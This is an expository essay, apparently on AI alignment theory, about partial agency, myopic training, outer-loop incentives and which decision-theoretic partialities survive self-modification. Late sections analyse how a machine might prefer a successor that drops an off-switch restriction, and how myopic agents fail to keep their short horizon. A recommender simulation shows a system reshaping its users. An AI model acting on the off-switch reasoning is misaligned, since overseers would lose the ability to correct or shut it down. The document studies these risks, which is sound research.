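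Demski discusses a design by Schmidhuber that makes weaker assumptions. The learner decides how often to evaluate its changes. If its average reward since a change is worse than its lifetime average, it undoes that change and everything it has changed since. Demski compares this to a person who responds to a bad period in life by getting amnesia. The design can fail even in a simple world. If the world subtracts 1 from the reward in the first round, 2 in the second and so on, recent rewards eventually always look worse than the lifetime average, and the learner undoes good changes along with bad ones. AIXI would have no difficulty, because it could learn to predict the decline and allow for it.

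Another approach is to learn predictions first and use them to judge acts. In actor-critic learning, the actor chooses acts and the critic predicts the total future reward. If the critic's estimate rises after an act, the actor becomes more likely to repeat that act. The critic can learn from its own prediction errors, and so supplies the feedback that the actor lacks.

The arrangement works only if the critic is trained to be accurate. If the actor could adjust the critic's estimates, it could make every act look excellent and would stop learning anything useful. Demski therefore suggests that learning to act may need a protected layer for beliefs, which changes only to fit the evidence. This would give a practical reason for the one-way fit between beliefs and the world. But the layer would also prevent the agent from taking full advantage of its beliefs. The agent couldn't use its practical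 aims to decide which facts are worth predicting accurately, or how much computation to spend on each, without the risk of corrupting the layer.

An agent that optimized through all its channels would treat its beliefs as another thing to adjust, and might remove the protection that had allowed it to learn. Demski found it odd that full agency might require a system split into two parts with different aims, a tension that partial agency doesn't involve.

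He then derived his conjecture from two premises. The first is that learning to act always requires a model, either learned or built in. The second is that having a model always makes an agent partial in some way. If both are true, no learning process produces a full agent.

Demski described the post as "slightly crazy" and gave neither premise a high probability. He points out that evolution is a counterexample to the first, because it selects on actual reproduction without predicting anything. But an animal can't learn from that signal during its life, because the signal is partly its own death. He supports the second premise with an example rather than a proof. Agents that use logical induction fail when they can simulate their predictor, and every fixed repair fails on some other problem. Some other kind of model might still avoid the difficulty.

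### Policies that survive their own consequences

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a more definite result about one widely used family of learners. It begins with an example about self-driving cars. Suppose a company randomly chooses each day whether its cars drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat the cars the same way every day, and careful driving looks better because it causes fewer accidents. But if the company makes all its cars careful, other drivers will find out and cut in front of them. The cars will then be slower than the experiment suggested and lose some of their safety advantage.

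In Bell and colleagues' model, the reward depends on the agent's act and also directly on its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each act, usually takes the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. They call a policy ratifiable if, when the agent follows it, every act the agent might choose is a best act.

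In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the other box holds 5. If the agent's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with the same probability. Taking only the opaque box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from taking one box | Average from taking both | Average for the policy |
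|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more in every row, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both. That policy earns 5, while always taking one box earns 10. The learner misses the better policy because it compares acts only within a row, and that policy's payoff is in a different row. It therefore applies the same stop-gradient as a player in a Nash equilibrium.

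Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. They assume that the learner gradually stops taking acts it estimates to be worse, and that its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on. If some other act were better under that policy, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect that, and it would change its policy. Such a learner therefore can't settle on taking one box in their version of Newcomb's problem.

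The result changes if the predictor foresees each act instead of only the probabilities. The learner then finds the opaque box full when it takes only that box and empty when it takes both, so ordinary learning leads it to take only the opaque box.

The final policy also depends on whether the learner keeps exploring. If it tries some acts only a few times, that policy need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that the acts it takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because the policy uses only one act. A learner that started with a low estimate for taking both boxes could settle on taking one and earn 10, without ever learning that taking both would have earned 15 under that policy.

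A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, Death has predicted your policy and will wait in Damascus or Aleppo. You get 10 if you choose the other city and nothing if you meet him. If you choose Damascus with probability p, he independently does the same, and you earn 20p(1 − p) on average. The best policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average, and it is also the only ratifiable policy.

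Some learners can't settle on a ratifiable policy. One common kind almost always takes the act with the highest estimated value and rarely tries the other. When it mostly goes to Damascus, it learns that Aleppo is safer and switches, then learns the opposite. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three acts where even learners that can mix their acts evenly move away from the only ratifiable policy when they get close to it. In their simulations of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities, and a loss takes away ten times as much reward as a win adds. The learners switch among the three acts in longer and longer cycles.

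The theorem supports Demski's suspicion, but only for learners that assign values to individual acts. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work has mostly considered learners that assign values to whole policies, and has usually found that such learners settle on the best policy they consider. In the Newcomb example, a learner of this kind could take both boxes for a thousand rounds, take one box for another thousand, and compare the two averages, 5 and 10. It would then choose to take one box.

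So a learning process can reward an agent for influencing outcomes through a predictor. But comparing taking one box with taking both still depends on something like an episode, because the learner has to assume that what it does in the first thousand rounds doesn't affect what it earns in the second thousand. If the predictor kept expecting the learner to take both boxes long after it had switched to taking one, taking one would look worse than it was.

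### An outer loop that restores a channel

Learning systems often contain one learning process inside another. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether the outer process can make a learner use its influence on the data it will receive later, even when the inner process ignores that influence. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and training.

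In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. This false prediction adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error later.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. Always defecting earns −0.5 a round, and always cooperating earns 0. The inner process rewards only the present round, so a learner that ignores its effect on the future should defect. Krueger and colleagues count defecting as passing.

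The outer loop was population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. After a certain number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as how fast each learner adjusts. It used the same measure of performance as the inner process.

The learners almost always passed both tests without the outer loop, but often failed when it was used with large populations. They failed more often when the outer loop made comparisons more frequently. Ofer had originally expected this of evolutionary search. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, so one that cooperated received the benefits itself and was more likely to be copied.

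Krueger and colleagues traced the failures to two causes, one of which is that the outer loop can reward effects over a longer period than the inner process does. They tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over a set number of steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when that number was greater than one.

The other cause is a correlation between a learner's present and previous acts. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round, so its present reward tends to be higher. This can favour cooperation even if the outer loop evaluates only a single step.

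The correlation can have this effect without an outer loop. The researchers tested Q-learning, a standard value-based method, with no weight on future rewards and a fixed rate of exploration. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. A learner that defects habitually keeps earning −0.5, so its estimate of the reward for defecting falls until it switches to cooperating. An occasional defection then earns 0.5 and raises the estimate again. Once the learner switches back to defecting, it soon earns −0.5 again and the estimate falls. Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only learners that settle on a policy as their exploration decreases to zero.

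Krueger and colleagues hid the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner came next. This recreates the shared world in which free riders win, and it reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop. But with ten learners and a comparison after every step, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

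These outer loops reward only some of the effects that the inner process leaves out. They compare learners over a limited period, so a learner gets no credit for benefits that arrive after the last comparison or that reach other learners too. The experiments are evidence that a short-sighted training rule doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, but they don't produce a full agent.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people left the service if its recommendations didn't interest them. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better or by changing which people used the service and what they liked. Over 20 trials, adding population-based training made it accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually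 only one type of user remained.

The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so the experiment tests whether the outer loop makes them larger. The loop enlarged them only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. At lower accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users less than those trained without it. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, which had worked in both simpler tests, did not work well here.

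## Which partialities reflection removes and which remain

An agent that is still partial after learning may still be able to change itself, as Demski noted when he doubted his own conjecture. How far it would move towards full agency depends on reflection, in which an agent evaluates its own way of deciding and can change it. The agent compares possible successors, which may be edited versions of itself or machines it builds to act in its place. A property is reflectively stable if an agent would keep it when choosing its successor.

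The agent has to compare successors by its current rule, so it drops a partiality only if its choice of successor changes what happens through the ignored channel, by a route that the current rule already counts. Suppose a firm follows CDT and has a rival who predicts its output. When the firm sets its output, it ignores the rival's response, because the output doesn't cause the prediction, and it produces 4. If the firm can first appoint a manager who always produces 6, and the rival finds out, the appointment causes the rival to cut its output to 3. The firm therefore counts the rival's response even under CDT, and it values the appointment at 18, compared with 16 for setting the output itself.

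The agent's model also has to include the channel. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) considers a machine that may overheat, where some acts take more computation than others. CDT is usually applied to a diagram that treats each act as a single event and omits the transistors that produce it. If the diagram leaves out heat, the machine can't tell which successors would run hotter, so reflection gives it no reason to prefer an efficient one. A search that tests real hardware can use a channel without modeling it. The paper also describes Bird and Layzell's 2002 evolutionary search for an oscillating circuit, which produced one that used the tracks on its motherboard as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

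### Choosing a successor at seven o'clock

Suppose an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) will face Newcomb's problem at noon and can choose its successor at 7:00. The predictor never errs. It may scan the successor's code at 8:00, or it may already have scanned the original agent at 6:00 and either filled the box or left it empty.

| | Successor takes one box | Successor takes both |
|---|---|---|
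| Scan at 8:00 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Scan at 6:00, box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Scan at 6:00, box empty | $0 | $1,000 |

If the scan is at 8:00, the choice of successor causes the prediction, so the agent builds a successor that takes one box. If the scan was at 6:00, nothing the agent builds can change the contents of the box, and taking both gains an extra $1,000 either way, so the agent builds a successor that takes both. A predictor that understood the agent at 6:00 would have foreseen this and left the box empty.

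Later successors inherit the omission. The successor may be able to choose its own successor at 9:00, but the contents of the box are no easier to change at 9:00 than at 7:00. The original agent would also avoid building anything that might later switch to taking one box, since it calculates that the switch would lose $1,000.

Researchers call the agent that CDT would choose "son of CDT". It is commonly described as acting like a UDT agent where a connection between its decisions and other people's formed after 7:00, and like a CDT agent where the connection formed earlier.

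Soares and Fallenstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma fits this description. Two identical programs each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating yields 2p on average and defecting yields 2p + 1, so an agent following CDT defects. Defecting is the right choice for someone who can alter one program after the copying, since the copy won't change. But someone who writes the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. An agent at 7:00 is in both positions, so it builds a successor that cooperates with later copies of that successor and defects against copies made from the original agent at 6:00.

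### Disputes over the son of CDT

UDT agents win more in Newcomb's problem, but this gives a CDT agent reason to build a UDT successor only for scans still to come. For the 6:00 scan, the same successor would, under CDT, give up $1,000 for nothing. If the predictor revised its prediction whenever it met a new successor, building one could be worthwhile, but only because the new design would then cause the new prediction, as in the 8:00 case.

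The description in terms of time is also slightly wrong. A predictor might make its prediction at 8:00 from a backup of the code saved at 6:00. If the agent chooses its successor between those times, the prediction comes after the choice but isn't affected by it.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* classes elections with Newcomb's problem because many voters reason alike. If we count only what each vote changes by itself, each of the 8,001 winning voters decided an election won by 8,001 to 8,000, and nobody decided one won by 8,003 to 8,000. Someone who regards similar voters as deciding together has more reason to vote. Suppose a voter following causal decision theory (CDT) can redesign itself on Monday and expects to spend Tuesday with people who will come to reason as it does. Its successor, known as son of CDT, seems to count the responses that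 its own design brings about, rather than every resemblance that arises after the redesign. So it would count the other people's votes only if they imitate or predict it, because otherwise the redesign doesn't make them vote.

The successor therefore also depends on what the agent expects to encounter. If the agent expected someone to pay large sums to agents that always take the alphabetically first option, it would build one of those. So "Son of CDT" may not refer to any single decision theory.

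### Blackmail that reaches back

Soares and Fallenstein show how expensive the remaining omission can be. In their example, a machine has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has its source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the machine pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the machine will pay.

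Once the virus is out, a machine following CDT pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A machine that would refuse to pay never gets the demand. So if the machine following CDT could redesign itself before the researcher obtained the code, CDT would lead it to make itself refuse.

In the retro blackmail variant, the researcher first obtains the machine's code, the machine can then redesign itself, and finally the researcher decides, taking the redesign into account. The machine treats the probability q that the virus is coming as fixed, because its redesign can't change the code the researcher already has. A successor that pays will lose $100 million × q on average, and one that refuses will lose at least $150 million × q, so the machine prefers a successor that pays unless q is zero. The researcher can work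 all this out from the original code, so the virus arrives and the machine loses $100 million. Even if the machine understood the whole arrangement in advance, by its own rule it never had an option that would have prevented the loss.

Weakness in bargaining can be stable for the same reason. One agent proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Suppose the second agent has worked out that the first follows CDT and has therefore decided to reject any offer below $9.99. The first agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It could build a successor that insists on keeping $5. But it regards the other's demand as already settled and expects that successor to get nothing, so it builds one that also accepts a cent.

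This works only if the second agent knows where the successor came from. If the successor can hide its origin, or if the second agent doesn't exist yet and will examine whomever it meets, then the successor's design influences the demand, and an agent following CDT will build a tougher successor. It's also unclear which machines count as descendants. If every machine built after the first agent following CDT counted, the second agent would have to treat nearly all of them as easy victims, including some that would never give in.

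EDT has a different omission that remains after reflection. An agent following EDT would build a successor that takes one box even after a 6:00 scan, because building it is evidence that the box is full. The agent's problems come from what it has already observed. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the letter about the damaged house with higher stakes. There is a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost the agent $150 million, and the agent receives a demand for $100 million. An agent following EDT pays once the demand arrives.

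Before any demand arrives, though, the agent's choice of successor gives no evidence about the scandal. A successor that pays would lose $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses would lose $0.6 million, so the agent builds one that refuses. If it waits until the demand arrives, it will prefer a successor that pays.

### Changes that need only reasoning

Some partial behavior can disappear without any redesign. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that values only the present episode's reward should press it. Designers might want an agent that does, because one that gives up reward now for more later might also behave well during training in order to do something else afterwards.

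However, the present agent may have lost 10 because its predecessor pressed, and its predecessor reasoned in much the same way. Each agent gets −9 if they all press and 0 if none do. Let c be the probability that the predecessor made the same choice as the present agent. Under EDT, pressing is worth 1 − 10c and refraining is worth −10(1 − c), so the agent refrains if c is above 0.55, even though it still doesn't care about the next episode. CDT treats the predecessor's choice as fixed, so under CDT the agent presses.

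Even an agent following CDT can behave differently when it is uncertain about its place in the sequence. Suppose that pressing instead takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. For an agent that assigns probability p to being past step 1,000, pressing is worth 1 − 10p, so it refrains once p exceeds 10%.

*Open Problems with Myopia* makes the same point with two selfish players, Alice and Bob. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Suppose there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before payoffs are assigned. If one tries to cooperate and the other tries to defect, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, the average of 2 and −1. Alice then does better by cooperating whatever Bob does, even if she cares only about her own payoff. She expects 1 instead of 0.5 if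 he cooperates, and 0.5 instead of −1 if he defects.

A final version has two buttons. One gives the present agent a reward of 1 and ends the run. The other reduces its reward by 1 and gives the previous agent 10. An agent that is sure it exists and isn't a simulation presses the first button. But the previous agent might have simulated the present agent to decide whether to let it exist. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), or suspects it is in that simulation, may give up the reward to satisfy the previous agent.

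### A rule against changing the rules

In response to these cases, *Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a deliberately limited "dumb decision theory". An agent following it should defect against copies of itself, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. It should try to cheat on deals that rest only on mutual prediction, and never doubt who or where it is. It should also never turn itself into an agent without these properties, or build one.

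CDT meets most of these requirements, perhaps all but the last. The last has to be separate because the others concern what the agent does once it faces a problem, while choosing a successor is an earlier decision. An agent that always takes both boxes can still replace itself, the day before, with one that takes only one box. It has a reason to do so because its habit will cost it $999,000 if it still has that habit when it is scanned at 8:00.

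One commenter remarked that such an agent wouldn't think of itself as dumb, and could conclude that agents that pay in counterfactual mugging waste money. It looks that way after the coin has landed heads, but before the toss the same agent can calculate that a successor that pays would earn $4,950 more on average. Another commenter thought that common training methods already reward most of the required behavior, but that the ban on self-modification would be hard to guarantee because long-term values would probably prevail as the agent kept reasoning.

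### Agents that value only the present

Long-term values create the pressure to change, so it matters how far ahead an agent's values reach. The agent discussed earlier gave present reward a weight of 1 and all later reward a weight of 1/2. In each of ten rounds it could give up 1 unit to get 1.5 in the next, and it always refused. If it can choose a successor in round 1 to act from round 2 on, it will install one that always makes the trade. That successor loses 1 in round 2 and gains a net 0.5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, even without the payment that would arrive in round 11. The total gain is 3, which is worth 1.5 to the agent at a weight of 1/2. The agent still refuses to trade in round 1, so its favoritism towards the present remains in that round only.

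An agent that gives later reward no weight values every program that might run tomorrow at zero, including its own, so it has no reason to keep its short horizon or to drop it. It wouldn't install a far-sighted program if that took a little effort now, but it would install one if someone offered it a cent. Designers who want a short-sighted machine to stay that way therefore can't rely on the machine to preserve the trait.

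The agent may stop being indifferent if it also counts correlated choices. Under EDT, choosing a successor that leaves the button alone can be evidence that earlier agents made the same kind of choice, and so that the agent's own predecessor didn't press it. That would spare the agent a loss of 10.

A short horizon isn't itself a partiality, but an agent with one can still be partial about its effects within the present step. It can't fix this by choosing a successor, because the successor arrives too late.

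### Does updateless decision theory keep itself?

CDT and EDT both recommend replacing themselves in some situations. UDT is the obvious candidate for a rule that doesn't. A UDT agent chooses its policy using a prior fixed before the scan, the coin toss or the demand, so it already takes into account what a CDT or EDT agent would want its successor to take into account.

Demski and colleagues turn this into theorems, which they describe as sketches. They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Their simplest theorem covers UDT 1.1, a version of the theory in which the agent picks its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behavior without it. For example, if one policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, another has it pretend to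 do so and then act as the rewired robot would. If only outward behavior affects utility, both policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

They call the condition about outward behavior a fairness assumption. They argue that any theorem of this kind needs one, because the world could otherwise punish agents for not rewriting themselves. But the assumption also excludes the time and energy that thinking uses, so under it a rewrite that made the robot think ten times faster and act identically would be worth nothing. The theorem therefore applies only to the effects of an agent's behavior, including those that pass through accurate predictions of it.

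Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, so no part of the agent has to trust another. A real agent has to work out many of its decisions as they arise and can't know in advance what they will be. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to UDT 1.0, an earlier version that uses the same prior but picks one response at a time.

This version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. It forgets its first choice but knows which round it is in. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent thinks it picks red in the other round with probability r, it expects $5r from picking red in this round and $10(1 − r) from picking green. It will pick red if r is above 2/3, even though it would do better by picking green both times. Such an agent has a reason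 to turn itself into one that chooses whole policies.

Demski and colleagues also prove that if we assume the agent never gets stuck in this way, it has no reason to modify itself. They object, however, that the agent then trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good." Their third theorem requires more reasoning from the agent, which knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later but not what it will then choose. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't set off further modifications. Forcing a later response must be worth the same as having a policy that already contains it. The agent must also expect its later choice to fit with its present one, and the two together to be worth at least as much as the best pair it could pick now.

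That last expectation is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which raise the usual difficulties of self-reference. Demski and colleagues expect some limit on self-modification to remain in any realistic theorem about agents that learn, because an agent can't, in any finite time, observe all the consequences of a permanent change.

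### When to stop learning

The theorems assume a given prior, but an agent with limited computing power starts with a poor one and improves its beliefs by calculating as well as by observing. If it has an hour of computing time now and expects to have a thousand hours later, it can decide now how its successor will use the results of the longer calculation. The successor then follows a policy that the agent chose before it knew those results, which is what updatelessness about logic and mathematics means. A self-modifying agent with growing computing power may therefore become updateless about whatever it hasn't yet calculated, even if it started with CDT or EDT.

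The agent doesn't become updateless about what it has already calculated, such as a digit of π, and neither do its successors. Choosing the policy earlier would again mean choosing with worse beliefs.

The two firms illustrate the trade-off. Each can immediately commit to producing 6, or wait, learn what the other has done and respond. If the rival waits, committing earns 18 and waiting earns 16. If the rival has committed, committing earns nothing and waiting earns 9, because the best response to 6 is 3. Let r be the firm's initial probability that its rival will wait. Committing is worth 18r and waiting is worth 16r + 9(1 − r), so the firm should commit if r is above 9/11, or about 0.82. If both firms start with r at 0.9, they commit and earn nothing, whereas if both start with r at 0.5, they wait and earn 16 each.

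The firm might try to improve its estimate of r before deciding, but a rival that can predict the firm may foresee this and commit because of it. The firm can't avoid this by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would also depend on the facts. It can instead fix in advance which facts its output may depend on. An updateless agent can learn freely in this way, provided that it responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted. The earlier self still has to rely on what it believed at the time, and two agents that start with different beliefs may make conflicting commitments.

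Sometimes the trade-off disappears. Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which a policy of paying costs $10 on heads and earns $100 on tails. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pay only if the estimate is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row its estimate is 11/12, so it refuses. In another version, the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and the agent should pay regardless of what it saw.

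An agent following UDT thus behaves as if it had updated on a fact when its predictors have also updated on it. Demski and colleagues would like an agent with limited computing power to treat its calculations this way, which would make a poor prior less harmful, but they don't yet know how to arrange this. One obstacle is that a calculating agent has no clear equivalent of an observation. Its whole state of belief could serve as one, but a statement describing that state is far longer than any the agent has assigned a probability to.

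### Goals over whole histories

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Shah argued that reasoning would undo partial agency regardless of what training had rewarded. He wrote that a system that can reason can follow the same argument he did. If it is trying to maximize some simple function of the history of the universe, it should then move towards full agency. He also thought that any partial agency training could produce would either handicap powerful systems too much or fail to last. In the post, Demski described attempts to engineer partial agency as a fight against "immense pressure", and wondered how a selection process that doesn't register a channel could keep agents from using it.

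Demski replied that he claimed only that the right incentives can produce partial agents as long as the rules of the game stay intact. He granted that a very intelligent organism can change the rules, as humans have done with evolution.

The successor test supports Shah's view that such a system would move towards full agency, though it may stop short. If an agent follows CDT and values all the money it will ever have, its goal covers the whole of history. At 7:00 it prepares for every later scan, but it still takes both boxes when the scan was at 6:00. It could recover the lost $1,000,000 only by choosing the program that would have had the best history, as Shah's algorithm outside the universe does. Under CDT, it instead chooses the successor that will cause the best history from now on. Both criteria concern whole histories, but more reasoning won't necessarily lead an agent from the second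 to the first, because by CDT's standard the switch would lose money.

Shah's argument is stronger against restrictions that designers add for safety. Suppose a machine values every parcel it will ever sort, and its code forbids it from interfering with its off switch. Interfering has ordinary causal effects, so even under CDT the machine would prefer a successor without the restriction, if it expects to get away with it. Demski and colleagues describe the desired alternative as a machine that trusts people, in the sense they give the word, and so has no preference for interfering with people's decision to modify it. The restriction would then follow from the machine's values, and the machine would have no reason to remove it.

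The table assumes an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own code.

| Partiality | Result of reflection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under CDT, ignoring predictions of the agent's acts | Removed for predictions based on the successor's code, kept for those based on older code | A new design can't change what a predictor learned from the old one |
| Under EDT, ignoring how the agent's policy affected what it has now observed | Removed if the agent chooses a successor before observing, kept otherwise | After the observation, a different successor is no longer good news |
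| Under UDT 1.0, choosing each response separately | Removed where the responses would clash | A whole policy scores higher by the same prior |
| Ignoring possibilities ruled out by earlier calculations | Kept | The agent gives them no weight when it chooses a policy |
| Favoring the present round over all later ones | Removed for later rounds, kept for the present one | The agent already weighs later rounds equally against each other |
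| Ignoring effects on other agents' decisions, as in LCDT | Undetermined | The agent also assumes that it can't affect its own later decisions |
| Ignoring the cost of the last round of deliberation | Kept | Weighing that cost would take another round |
| Fitting forecasts to the world and never the reverse | Kept where forecasts guide other choices | Distorted forecasts lead to worse choices |
| Declining to rewrite the utility function for an easy high score | Kept if the agent predicts the effects of the rewrite | The present function gives the result a low score |
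| Leaving an off switch alone | Removed if it is only a restriction, kept if the agent values deferring to people | Interfering has causal effects that the agent already counts |
| Ignoring side effects within the present step, in an agent that values nothing later | Undetermined | Every successor is worth the same to it |
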